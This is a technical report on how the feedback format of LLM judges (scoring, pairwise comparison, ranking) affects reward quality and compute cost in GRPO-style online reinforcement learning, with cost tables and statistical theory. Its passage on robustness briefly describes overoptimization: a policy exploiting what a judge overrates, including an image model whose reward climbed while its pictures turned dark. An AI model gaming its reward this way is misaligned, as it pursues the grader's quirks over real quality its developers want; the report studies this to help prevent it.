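# Scoring, comparing or ranking: how the cost of judging shapes feedback in online reinforcement learning

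## What are pointwise, pairwise and listwise judgments, and how do they become a reward?

Reinforcement learning trains a model by letting it act, grading what it did, and adjusting it so that well-graded behaviour becomes more likely. A language model acts by writing an answer to a prompt or carrying out a series of steps such as searches and edits. Researchers call either one a rollout, and they call the model in training the policy. A program can grade some rollouts by running code against tests or checking a final number. No program can grade an essay or a piece of advice this way, so developers use another model, called the judge.

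Training is online when the rollouts come from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the widely used GRPO training algorithm, compared this with offline sampling, where all the answers come from the model as it was before training. The two did about equally well early on, but the online version did better later. Online training needs new judgments throughout, because each update slightly changes the policy, which then produces answers that nobody has graded.

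One step of training goes like this:

1. The policy writes several rollouts for each prompt in a batch. The rollouts for one prompt form a group.
2. The judge evaluates them.
3. The training software turns the judge's verdicts into one number per rollout, the reward.
4. It compares each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage.
5. It adjusts the policy so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

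For a sense of scale, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained small policies at Meta on batches of 32 prompts with 8 rollouts each, for up to 1,000 training steps. The judging method in step 2 and the conversion in step 3 are both design choices.

### Three formats

A pointwise judge reads one rollout at a time and gives it a score. The score is already a reward, so step 3 is trivial. Aggarwal and colleagues call this the most computationally efficient option.

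A pairwise judge reads two answers to the same prompt and returns a preference, or a score for each. One preference is not yet a reward for either answer, so something has to combine many of them. The most direct method is all-pairs comparison, in which every rollout meets every other rollout in its group. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, a method for training image generators, then use the win rate as the reward:

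win rate of *i* = (number of groupmates that *i* beats) / (*n* − 1)

where *n* is the size of the group. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline for long-form text with the same reward. Aggarwal and colleagues have the judge score both answers and average a rollout's scores over all its comparisons, which keeps some information about how large the differences were. They also judge every pair twice with the order reversed (an order swap), since language models tend to favour an answer for its position in the prompt. Their cheaper variant picks one rollout at random as a pivot and compares all the others with it alone.

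A listwise judge reads three or more rollouts together and returns a ranking or a list of scores. *RewardAnything* (2025) describes a judge that scores and ranks all the candidates in a single call.

Comparison is usually favored because saying which of two similar answers is better is easier than scoring either one. *EvoRS* (2026), which sorts reward methods by scoring protocol, agrees for answers that differ subtly, but adds that pairwise judging is sensitive to the order of the answers and costs more. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) points out that listwise scores can shift when the set of candidates changes, so the same essay might get a 7 among weak rivals and a 5 among strong ones.

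Papers use these terms inconsistently. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, call DeepSeek's judge pointwise because it gives every answer its own score, even though it can read several answers in one prompt. This report defines the format by the number of rollouts read together, so it counts a prompt with several answers as pairwise or listwise. Because a claim about "pointwise" judges can use either definition, it helps to check how many answers were in the prompt.

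### Scalar and generative judges

Different kinds of model can judge in the same format. To make a scalar reward model, engineers replace a language model's word-producing output layer with one that produces a single number. The model computes that number in one forward pass, without generating text. A generative reward model first writes text, often including long reasoning, and software extracts the score or preference from that text.

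Generative judges take time to write their critiques. A survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, finds that they usually have higher latency than scalar judges, but typically beat scalar judges built on the same base model in some reasoning settings. A generative judge can also use extra compute to produce several different critiques of the same answer, whereas a scalar model returns the same number every time. DeepSeek's researchers add up the scores from these critiques, which gives a finer scale than the original 1 to 10.

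### How pairs teach a model to score single answers

Most scalar reward models learn from pairs, by way of a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 and that statisticians have used to rank sports teams. It gives each competitor a hidden strength *r* and says:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). Equal strengths give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%.

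To train a reward model, engineers run it separately on the answer a person preferred and the answer the person rejected. They then minimise −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected), which pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down. Only the loss compares the two scores, and it isn't used after training. The trained model takes one prompt and one answer and returns a single score.

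A reward model has to score answers that were never in a comparison. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts two uses of the formula. Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between anonymous models, had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model, which is plenty for estimating each model's strength. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in just one comparison, far too few to estimate its strength separately. The reward model has to learn which features of a text go with winning and use them to predict scores for new answers. These predictions become less reliable as new answers differ more from the ones it learned from, which is a problem in online training because the policy keeps changing.

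The formula also doesn't set a zero point, because adding 5 to every strength changes none of the probabilities. If both answers in every training pair share a prompt, as they usually do, the offset can differ from one prompt to the next. An answer that scores 3 on one prompt is then not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another.

### The format of the data and the format of the call

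So people can give preferences in one format while the judge uses another during training. A classic example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people gave listwise judgments, ranking between four and nine answers at a time. The developers split each ranking into pairs, 6 for four answers and 36 for nine, and used a pairwise loss to train a model that gives each answer a single score. During reinforcement learning, that model judged pointwise, scoring answers one by one.

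Many arguments about formats conflate whether to collect comparisons with whether the judge should compare rollouts at every training step. If people compare more reliably than they score, that is a good reason to collect comparisons, but evidence about human raters does not settle what the judge should do during training.

Generative judges can also be trained on pairs of answers and then score one answer at a time. Song and colleagues sample several written critiques, each with a score, for both answers in a pair. They reward a critique when its score correctly places its answer above or below the other answer's scores. The trained judge did better than earlier pointwise generative judges on standard tests and came close to the leading pairwise ones.

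Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Score*, tried something similar for generated images, but their judge drifted toward giving very high and very low scores because a Bradley-Terry reward keeps growing as the gap between the two scores widens, even when the order is already right. They fixed this by giving the full reward once the gap passes a set margin. In the other direction, Aggarwal and colleagues describe a recipe in which a stronger model rates answers and its ratings train either a pointwise judge or a comparative one.

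### From rewards to an update

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, turns the rewards of a group into advantages with one line of arithmetic:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the group's own rewards. In the original setup, *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 answers per question and assigned each answer's advantage to all of its tokens.

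Adding a constant to all the rewards in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, does not change the advantages. Bradley-Terry scores are defined only up to an added constant, which is therefore harmless within a group. *RePO* (2025) notes that a group in which every rollout earns the same reward contributes no signal, because every advantage is zero.

Suppose a policy writes four answers, A to D. A pointwise judge gives them 8, 8, 6 and 2 out of 10. A pairwise judge compares all six pairs and prefers A to B, B to C and C to D, with no contradictions.

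| Rollout | Score | Advantage from scores | Wins | Win rate | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +0.82 | 3 | 1.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 8 | +0.82 | 2 | 0.67 | +0.45 |
| C | 6 | 0.00 | 1 | 0.33 | −0.45 |
| D | 2 | −1.63 | 0 | 0.00 | −1.34 |

A and B receive the same score, so the update does not favour the better one. Comparison separates them. It also changes C from neutral to discouraged, and it penalises D less, because the win rate counts D's three losses but not how badly it lost.

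Such ties occur in practice. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 for scores from 0 to 100 and got only about 20 distinct values, with 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt tied. In *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), one judge's scores similarly bunched together, at the extremes, but its rankings almost never tied.

Nearly tied scores cause a different problem, because dividing by their tiny standard deviation inflates the advantages. Scores of 7.1, 7.0, 7.0 and 6.9, for example, produce advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, about as large as those for a group with real differences. Wang and colleagues call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for image generators that learn to exploit quirks of their reward model. They propose using win rates instead. Win rates alone don't remove the problem, because any strict ranking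 of four answers yields advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45, however alike the answers are. They help only if the judge gets close comparisons right more often than it gets small score differences right. Wang and colleagues argue that it does, but experiments have to show this. In versions of GRPO that skip the division, the size of the score gaps directly affects the advantages.

Win rates also average exactly one half in any group without ties. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, observe that their sum is constant, so no improvement in the policy can raise the group's average reward. The policy can still improve, because training rewards each answer for beating the others in its group. But a developer can't tell from the average reward whether the answers are getting better or worse.

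### Two ways to save and three things to lose

A developer short of compute can switch to a format that needs less of it, such as single scores instead of all-pairs comparison, or keep the format and use a judge that is smaller or writes no reasoning. These two choices are independent, since a small scalar model and a large reasoning model can both be pointwise. Published comparisons often change both at once, for instance from a small scalar model that scores responses to a large generative model that compares them, so the difference in results cannot be attributed to the format.

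The most obvious risk of cheaper judging is that it puts the answers within a group in the wrong order. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the order right, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the best answer on top. That is enough for picking the best answer, but GRPO's advantages also depend on the gaps between scores. Scores of 8, 6, 4 and 2 give the second-best answer an advantage of +0.45, so training encourages it. Scores of 9, 3, 2 and 1 put the answers in the same order but give the second-best answer an advantage of −0.24, so training discourages it.

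A judge is calibrated if its scores and stated probabilities mean the same thing across prompts and over time. A 7 for a poem and a 7 for a legal summary then stand for similar quality, and answers given a 70% chance of winning do win about 70% of the time. A judge can be well calibrated without ordering answers well, or the reverse. In Landesberg's data, the judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but at only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the agreement was about which prompts drew good answers. GRPO discards that part of the agreement when it subtracts the group mean. Calibration still matters for developers who want to compare checkpoints, drop prompts that score below a threshold, or add the judge's score to another reward.

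A judge is robust if its verdicts depend only on the quality of an answer, and not on features such as length, confident style or position in the prompt. A fixed test can measure part of this. RM-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Song and colleagues use, checks whether a judge detects subtle changes of content and ignores changes of style. The harder part appears only in training, when the policy has thousands of steps to find whatever the judge overrates. A judge that does well on a fixed test can still fail here through what researchers call overoptimization, where the reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Wang and colleagues show an image model whose reward climbed steadily while its pictures turned unnaturally dark.

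## What does judging cost during an online training run?

The cost of judging a training step depends on how often the software calls the judge, how many tokens (words and word fragments) the judge reads and writes per call, and how many calls can run at once. The feedback format largely determines the number of calls. The choice of judge affects the other two factors as much as the format does, and in some published runs it affects them more.

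### Calls and tokens

For a group of *n* answers, each *L* tokens long, a pointwise judge needs *n* calls and reads *nL* tokens of answers. All-pairs comparison needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2 calls with two answers in each, so the judge reads every answer *n* − 1 times, or *n*(*n* − 1)*L* tokens in total. Judging each pair in both orders doubles both numbers. Comparing one pivot answer with each of the others takes *n* − 1 calls and 2(*n* − 1)*L* tokens. A listwise judge takes the whole group in one call and reads *nL* tokens, the same number as the pointwise judge.

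For a batch of 128 prompts with 16 answers each, and answers of 1,000 tokens, the numbers are:

| Format | Calls per group | Calls per step | Answer tokens read per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | *n* | 2,048 | 2.0 million |
| All pairs | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 | 15,360 | 30.7 million |
| All pairs, order swap | *n*(*n* − 1) | 30,720 | 61.4 million |
| Pivot | *n* − 1 | 1,920 | 3.8 million |
| Listwise, whole group | 1 | 128 | 2.0 million |

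All-pairs comparison therefore takes 7.5 times as many calls as pointwise scoring and processes 15 times as much response text. Every call also repeats the question and the grading instructions. If those run to 500 tokens, they add about 1 million tokens to the total for pointwise scoring, 7.7 million for all-pairs comparison and 64,000 for listwise ranking. A server that caches the shared opening of its prompts avoids reprocessing some of these tokens.

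Doubling the group size doubles the number of pointwise calls and roughly quadruples the number of pairs. With groups of 8, as in the runs by Aggarwal and colleagues, judging every pair in both orders takes 56 calls per prompt, compared with 8 for pointwise scoring. With the 64 answers per question that *DeepSeekMath* used, it would take 4,032 calls instead of 64. People who disagree about whether pairwise judging is practical may be assuming different group sizes.

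Listwise judging has limits, although it looks efficient in this table. Sixteen answers of 16,000 tokens each make a prompt of 256,000 tokens, more than many judges can read. The judge also has to discuss all sixteen answers in one reply, which will probably be longer than a verdict on a single answer. Part of a language model's computation, relating each token to the earlier ones, also grows with the square of the prompt's length.

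The order swap is the easiest step to cut, but developers use it because a judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first. Bai and colleagues showed three open judges from Alibaba's Qwen family pairs of images in both orders. The 72-billion-parameter judge contradicted itself on about 25% of the pairs, and the two smaller ones on 44% and 55%. Developers can instead pick the order at random, which requires no extra judgments. In all-pairs comparison, each answer then comes first in about half of its comparisons, and much of the order bias averages out of its win rate. With a pivot, each answer has only one comparison, so the bias can't average out.

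### Compute and waiting time

Compute is the total work the GPUs do, and it largely determines the bill. Latency is how long the training run has to wait, and it can fall while compute rises, or the reverse.

How long judging takes depends largely on whether the judge has to write anything. *Jet-RL* (2026), which describes a system for faster training, divides a training step into prefill (reading text), decode (writing text) and training itself. During prefill, a GPU can process all the tokens in parallel, but decoding produces one token at a time because each token depends on those before it. A scalar reward model only does prefill. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) points out that this avoids the token-by-token wait that makes generation slow.

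A generative judge also has to decode its output one token at a time, so reasoning for 1,000 tokens before giving a score takes 1,000 sequential steps. *StageBreaker* (2026), a paper on training video generators, describes an extreme case in which the judge processes many frames of each video and writes a long chain of reasoning, then repeats both whenever it calls a tool to fetch more frames.

*SortedRL* (2026) explains that decoding is slow mostly because the GPU has to keep loading the model's weights from memory. But one load can serve many texts at once, so a server produces far more tokens per second when it handles hundreds of calls together than when it handles one. Judging is well suited to this batching because the calls for different answers or pairs don't depend on each other.

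A server that can run 512 judge calls at once, at 10 seconds per call, would score the batch above pointwise in four waves of calls, or 40 seconds. Comparing all pairs would take thirty waves, or five minutes, and judging each pair in both orders would double that to ten. With thirty such servers, all pairs in a single order would finish in 10 seconds. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons per group, but they come in four rounds, and each round must finish before the next can start. The tournament would take 50 seconds on one server. On thirty servers it would still take 40 seconds, four times as long as all pairs, despite needing an eighth as many comparisons.

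In synchronous training the update also has to wait for the slowest call, and more calls make it more likely that at least one will hang. If one call in 10,000 hangs, the chance of this happening is about 18% in a step with 2,048 calls and 95% in a step with 30,720. Developers can set a time limit and drop the late verdicts, but then some answers get their rewards from fewer comparisons.

Formats also differ in how early judging can start. The answers in a batch finish at very different times. In measurements from *History Rhymes* (2025), the GPU that finished first sat idle for about 76% of the rollout phase. A pointwise judge can score each answer as soon as it is complete, while a pairwise judge has to wait for the slower of its two answers and a listwise judge for the whole group. Pointwise judging therefore has a latency advantage that the number of calls doesn't reflect.

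### Where the judge lives

A large judge takes up memory even when idle. At the usual 16 bits per parameter, a 72-billion-parameter model needs 144 gigabytes for its weights alone, while an A100, a common data-center GPU, has at most 80. The judge and the policy can alternate on the same GPUs, which adds time for swapping, or the judge can have its own GPUs, which go unused while the policy generates responses.

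In *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter policy learned to answer medical questions on one machine with eight H200 GPUs, and a 32-billion-parameter judge on a second machine scored its answers against several criteria. Each step took about 115 seconds: 40 for the rollouts, 60 for judging and 15 for the update. Because the stages ran one after another, each machine was idle about half the time.

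Asynchronous training fills those gaps by judging one batch while the policy writes the next. The time per step is then

T = max(T_rollout, T_judge) + T_update

which gives 75 seconds here instead of 115. A change to the judge's setup cut judging from 60 to 18 seconds, with a slight drop in the final score on a medical test. Under the same formula a step then takes 55 seconds, and judging adds no waiting at all, because the rollouts take longer anyway.

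Overlapping the stages does not reduce the judge's work. It also makes training slightly less online, because the policy generates each new batch before learning from the previous one. A one-step lag is probably harmless in most cases, but the lag grows if the judge is so slow that batches pile up.

### Three cost figures and what they include

In *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?*, Akarajaradwong, Chaksangchaichot and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models with two different rewards for answer quality. One was based on an answer's similarity to a reference answer, measured with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that can be compared. The other came from a 72-billion-parameter judge, which checked whether an answer covered the reference answer and whether it contradicted it.

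Training with the embedding reward took 104 hours on one A100 GPU and cost about $85. Training with the judge took 132 hours on two A100s, or 264 GPU-hours, and cost about $216. Using the judge therefore cost 2.5 times as much but lengthened training by only 27%. Of the 160 extra GPU-hours, 132 came from the GPU that hosted the judge and 28 from the longer run on the other GPU. Both rewards were pointwise, so the extra cost comes from the bigger judge and can't be used to compare formats.

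Budget also shaped the choice of judge here. The researchers ruled out the strongest reasoning models as too slow or too expensive for online training, and they ran the 72-billion-parameter substitute with 4-bit weights, which fits on one GPU. The savings did not clearly hurt results. The embedding reward gave the better combined score for all three trained models on the test closest to the training data, but the judge did better for two of the three on a harder test about tax rulings.

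In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the best isolated measurement of how much work comparing takes. They trained small models on math problems without an answer key. The policy wrote eight solutions to each problem, and an answer earned more reward the more often it appeared among them. To make this vote more reliable, they had the policy read two of its own solutions at a time and write only a final answer, which counted as another vote. Comparing every pair in both orders took 56 comparisons per problem, or 7,168 per step of 128 problems.

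On eight A100s with a 1.7-billion-parameter policy, replacing a vote-counting baseline with all-pairs comparison raised the reward stage from 0.40 to 19.22 seconds per step, and the total for all timed stages from 37.71 to 59.12 seconds. Peak memory hardly changed because the policy did the comparing, so no second model had to be loaded. The baseline uses no judge, so the gap does not measure the difference between comparing and scoring. The added time is also close to a best case for all-pairs comparison, because the model was small and wrote only a few tokens each time, which let the setup get through about 370 comparisons per second. A large judge that reasons before each verdict would be far slower.

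Kim, In and colleagues (2026), in *PAIR*, give much more dramatic numbers, but theirs are estimates. They train agents that use tools over several steps, and they want a reward for every step. By their figures, a call to GPT-4o-mini as the judge takes about 500 milliseconds, while their alternative, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations, takes 0.2 milliseconds. They estimate that the GPT-4o-mini judge would need 2.8 hours for the 20,000 judgments in a run of the size they used, and 107 GPU-hours for the 770,000 in a larger one.

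Those totals are the number of calls multiplied by the time per call, which assumes the calls run one at a time. The larger run has 256 rollouts per training step. If the software judged 256 agent steps at a time, and each call still took half a second, the 107 hours would shrink to about 25 minutes over the whole run. The fees for 770,000 calls would stay the same, so judging every agent step would still be expensive, but the estimate overstates the delay.

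### When judging is the bottleneck

In most published measurements, generating rollouts takes far longer than any other part of training. *History Rhymes* reports that rollouts took 91% of training time in a math run and 84% in a coding run when models could write up to 16,000 tokens per answer. At 32,000 tokens, the share passed 95%. A survey, *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, and notes that the share depends on the cost of computing rewards, among other things.

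A program can check most math and code, so training runs on those tasks barely need a judge. They mainly show how long the rest of the step can take. According to *SortedRL*, a single rollout phase for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes. A minute of judging would lengthen that step by less than 7%, whereas it more than doubled the step in the medical run above.

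| Run | Writing rollouts | Judging | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| *History Rhymes*, math, up to 16,000 tokens | 91% | in "everything else" | 9% |
| Ye and colleagues, vote counting only | 53% | 1% | 46% |
| Ye and colleagues, with comparisons | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*, 32-billion-parameter judge | 35% | 52% | 13% |

*StageBreaker* reports judging and updating as a single figure for its video runs, so they don't fit into these columns. The two stages together took 63% to 75% of each step across two training algorithms and two judges that write out their reasoning.

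A rough formula explains most of this spread. If the judge writes *J* tokens per call and makes *C* calls per group, then for every token that the policy writes, the judge writes

(*C* / *n*) × (*J* / *L*)

tokens. Take groups of 8 and verdicts of 500 tokens. With answers of 1,000 tokens, the ratio is 0.5 for pointwise judging, 1.75 for all pairs and 3.5 with an order swap. With answers of 16,000 tokens, the same three ratios are 0.03, 0.11 and 0.22. A judge that is larger than the policy makes each of its tokens more expensive, and the formula leaves out reading, which all-pairs comparison multiplies. Still, the pattern is clear enough. Judging is the bottleneck when answers are short and the judge is large, writes a lot or makes many calls. When the policy writes very long answers, or spends minutes working with tools, even a thorough comparison may add little to the wait. The exception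 is a judge that has to grade every step of an agent's work.

The judging format accounts for the largest share of a training run's resources on ordinary chat and short writing tasks, which are also the tasks that need a judge.

### What a fixed budget buys

Money saved on judging can pay for more answers per prompt, more prompts or more training steps. In the medical run, the faster judge setup cuts a step from 115 to 73 seconds without any overlap, so the same machines complete 58% more steps per hour. It takes an experiment to find out whether the extra steps make up for a slightly worse result per step, and comparing the setups at an equal number of steps can't answer that.

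Ye and colleagues tested one such trade directly. They let the run without comparisons spend its time on additional answers instead:

| Setup | Seconds per step | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 answers, no comparisons | 54.43 | 34.38 |
| 8 answers, with comparisons | 74.74 | 35.19 |
| 16 answers, no comparisons | 76.88 | 34.66 |
| 64 answers, no comparisons | 272.23 | 34.42 |

The comparisons scored about half a point higher than doubling the number of answers, in nearly the same time. That difference is smaller than the error margins on the scores, so it is weak evidence that comparisons are better. The result for 64 answers is clearer, because it took 3.6 times as long as the version with comparisons and gained nothing. However, the reward in this experiment was a vote, and the researchers suspect that a bigger vote also makes wrong majorities more influential. Additional answers might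 help more with a judge that assesses quality.

*Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment with 1,668 training runs on six small models, suggests the opposite. It tested finer feedback on math solutions than a reward for the final answer alone. The researchers stopped each solution at five points, had the policy finish it four times from each point, and used the success rates to work out which parts had helped. This method doesn't use a judge, but it involves a similar trade-off, giving better information about each answer in exchange for fewer updates.

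The extra continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, ordinary training made 584 updates and training with the finer reward made 50. On one 1.5-billion-parameter model, training with the finer reward was 1.5 percentage points ahead after an equal number of updates, but 14.3 points behind at equal tokens and 7.8 points behind at equal GPU time.

The gap between those last two figures shows that token counts can be a poor measure of training time. The continuations took little time per token because the server generated them in large batches and training never had to process them. With the same number of tokens, the run with the finer reward took 0.14 hours and ordinary training took 0.43. The policy never trains on a judge's reasoning either, so counting tokens will tend to overstate the time judging takes.

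Choosing better prompts was the extra step that improved results. Singh and colleagues used one forward pass to predict how likely the model was to solve each candidate problem, then trained mostly on those closest to a 50% chance. With the same number of tokens, this raised scores by 1.7 points on one model and 0.8 on another. These gains are small, and ordinary training with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of them. The experiments also used math problems, where a program already gave the right reward for the final answer. Better feedback has more room to help when the basic reward comes from an unreliable judge.

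How much more can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose a rollout costs *c_r*, a judgment costs *c_j*, and the developer averages *k* independent judgments of each rollout. Let *s* be the variance that comes from which prompts and rollouts the run happens to sample, and *v* the variance of a single judgment. With *m* rollouts, the noise in the training signal is (*s* + *v*/*k*)/*m*, and the cost is *m*(*c_r* + *k·c_j*). For a fixed budget, the noise is lowest at

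*k* = √( (*c_r* / *c_j*) × (*v* / *s*) )

If a rollout costs 16 times as much as a judgment and the two variances are equal, it is best to judge each rollout four times. If rollouts and judgments cost the same, one judgment is enough, and any remaining money should go to new rollouts. Repeated judging therefore makes the most sense for long, expensive rollouts, where it also adds the smallest percentage to the total cost. For short answers, cheap judging can be the right choice even when the judge is fairly noisy. However, repeated judging only reduces errors that average out, and a judge that overrates long answers will do so in all four judgments.

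## How much can be learned from a score, a comparison or a ranking?

That formula takes the variance of a single judgment as given, but the variance depends on the format, because a score, a comparison and a ranking measure the same hidden quality in different ways. Psychologists and statisticians worked out most of the theory for human judges, long before anyone trained a language model.

### Quality as a noisy impression

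In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, proposed a way to measure qualities that have no physical unit, such as the excellence of handwriting. People who judge the same two samples twice sometimes change their minds. Thurstone's explanation is that a sample makes a slightly different impression each time. The impressions follow a bell curve around the sample's true scale value *S*, with a spread σ, and the judge prefers whichever sample makes the better impression at that moment. If sample 1 wins a proportion *p* of the trials, then

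S₁ − S₂ = x · √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

where *x* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to *p* on a normal curve, and *r* is the correlation between the two impressions.

Thurstone lists five cases, each making more simplifying assumptions than the last. The simplest, Case V, sets all the spreads equal and *r* to zero, which gives S₁ − S₂ = 1.41·x·σ. A sample that wins 76% of the time is then one σ better. As with Bradley-Terry, comparisons determine quality only up to an added constant, so Thurstone picks one sample as the zero point.

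The correlation *r* matters, although Case V leaves it out. A judge in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes *r* positive, and the shared error cancels when the judge compares them. Contrast makes *r* negative, because a very good sample makes its neighbour look worse, and the gap between them then looks bigger than it is.

Unequal spreads also make it hard to infer gaps from win rates. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* describes three samples, A, B and C, each with a spread 1.5 times that of the one before. B beats A 71% of the time and C beats B equally often, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B, because a win rate measures a gap relative to the noise. The noise could easily be larger for a long technical answer than for a short one.

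The Bradley-Terry formula has the same structure as Case V, with a slightly different curve.

### What one comparison reveals

Under Bradley-Terry, one comparison carries *p*(1 − *p*) units of information about the gap between two answers, where *p* is the chance that the better one wins. After *m* comparisons of the same pair, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly

1 / √( *m* · *p*(1 − *p*) )

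The information from one comparison is 0.25 for evenly matched answers, 0.20 when the better one wins 73% of the time, 0.10 at 88% and 0.01 at 99%. Measuring the gap at 99% therefore takes about 25 times as many comparisons as measuring it to the same precision for evenly matched answers, because lopsided pairs nearly always give the same result. The better answer wins 98% of the time with a lead of 4 and 99.8% with a lead of 6, so a few dozen comparisons aren't enough to distinguish those leads.

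Thurstone made the same point, with weights that give an observed proportion of 0.55 almost nine times the influence of one of 0.99. Sun and colleagues' error bound for neural reward models divides by the same factor, *p*(1 − *p*). They conclude that developers should collect comparisons between answers that are fairly close in reward.

This information is about the size of a gap, though. Finding out which answer is better takes more comparisons when the two are close. If the better answer wins 55% of the time, a majority vote needs about 270 independent comparisons to be right with 95% probability. At 73% it needs 11, and at 99% it needs only one. Picking the worse answer from a close pair lowers quality only slightly, although it counts as a full loss in a win rate.

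### What a ranking adds

The standard model for rankings is Plackett-Luce. Plackett (1975), in *The Analysis of Permutations*, defined a probability for every possible order of a set of objects and applied the results to election votes, among other data. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes the model as repeatedly choosing the best item that remains. If r₁ is the strength of the item in first place, r₂ that of the item in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is the product, over every place *k*, of

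exp(r_k) / (exp(r_k) + exp(r_k+1) + … + exp(r_K))

If three answers have strengths of 2, 1 and 0, the best one is ranked first with probability 0.67. The second-best is then ranked above the last with probability 0.73, so the whole ranking is correct with probability 0.49. With two answers, the model reduces to Bradley-Terry.

A ranking of eight answers implies 28 pairwise results, but they aren't worth 28 separate comparisons. If A beats B and B beats C, the ranking forces A to beat C. For answers of nearly equal quality, the Plackett-Luce formula implies that ranking *K* of them carries as much information as

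2 × (K − 1 − 1/2 − 1/3 − … − 1/K)

separate comparisons. That is 3.8 comparisons for four answers, 10.6 for eight and 25 for sixteen. So a listwise judge that reads eight answers once can replace a pairwise judge that reads about 21 answers in ten or eleven calls, provided that it is as careful with eight answers as with two.

### When comparing beats scoring

A noiseless score gives more information than a comparison, which yields only one bit, but a noisy score may give less. Anyone can turn a set of scores into comparisons by checking which is higher, and processing data can't add information to it. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) explains that this doesn't make scores always at least as good as comparisons, because the argument assumes that people make the same errors in both tasks.

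They tested the assumption with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, and chance decided whether a worker scored or compared. The researchers converted the scores into comparisons and counted the errors. In the figures from their longer paper, Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, report that direct comparison had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks:

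| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% |
| Spelling mistakes in a text | 40% | 42% |
| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% |

The relevance and tagline tasks have no correct answers, so their figures measure how often workers disagreed. Those two tasks are the most like judging an essay, and the benefit of comparing was least clear in them. Comparing was also quicker in all seven tasks, but the workers saw the items in pairs, so they may have had fewer answers to give.

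Their theory then asks how much less noisy a comparison has to be. A score is the true quality plus an error with standard deviation σ_c. A comparison shows only the sign of the true difference plus an error with standard deviation σ_o. If *n* judgments cover *d* items evenly, the average squared error per item is

scoring: σ_c² · d/n

comparing: between b_low · σ_o² · d/n and b_high · σ_o² · d/n

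Comparing is better if b_high·σ_o² < σ_c², and scoring is better if b_low·σ_o² > σ_c². The constants b_high and b_low depend on the noise and on how widely quality varies, but not on *d* or *n*. Once there are enough judgments for the theorem to hold, collecting more doesn't change which format is better.

In practice, however, the condition is almost useless. With qualities between −1 and 1 and σ_o = 1, the constants in the 2014 paper are about 0.00002 and 10,000, and the condition doesn't settle anything between them.

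When the answers are nearly equal, the error can be calculated directly from Thurstone's model. For eight answers and *n* judgments, after removing the arbitrary zero point, the average squared error is about 7σ_c²/n for scoring and 4.8σ_o²/n for comparing all pairs equally often. Comparing is therefore more accurate if σ_o is less than about 1.21 times σ_c.

This condition is harder to satisfy than it sounds, because σ_o is the noise in a difference between two answers. If a judge forms two independent impressions, each with noise σ_c, and reports only which answer is better, σ_o is 1.41σ_c, and the judge would do better to report the two scores. A comparison is better than scoring only if it cancels enough of the error that the two impressions share, which in Thurstone's terms means a correlation *r* above about 0.27.

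The threshold also depends on which cost the developer holds equal. The figures in the last column are for a judge whose scores put 70% of pairs in the right order.

| Held equal | Comparing wins if σ_o is below | Pairs that comparison must get right |
|---|---|---|
| Number of calls | 1.21σ_c | 73% |
| Answer tokens read | 0.85σ_c | 81% |
| Nothing: 28 comparisons against 8 scores | 2.26σ_c | 63% |

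The percentages are slightly too low because the calculation treats the answers as nearly equal. Even so, they show that a pairwise judge with 75% accuracy beats a pointwise judge when each format covers the group once, and also when both make the same number of calls, but does worse for the same amount of work if most of that work is reading.

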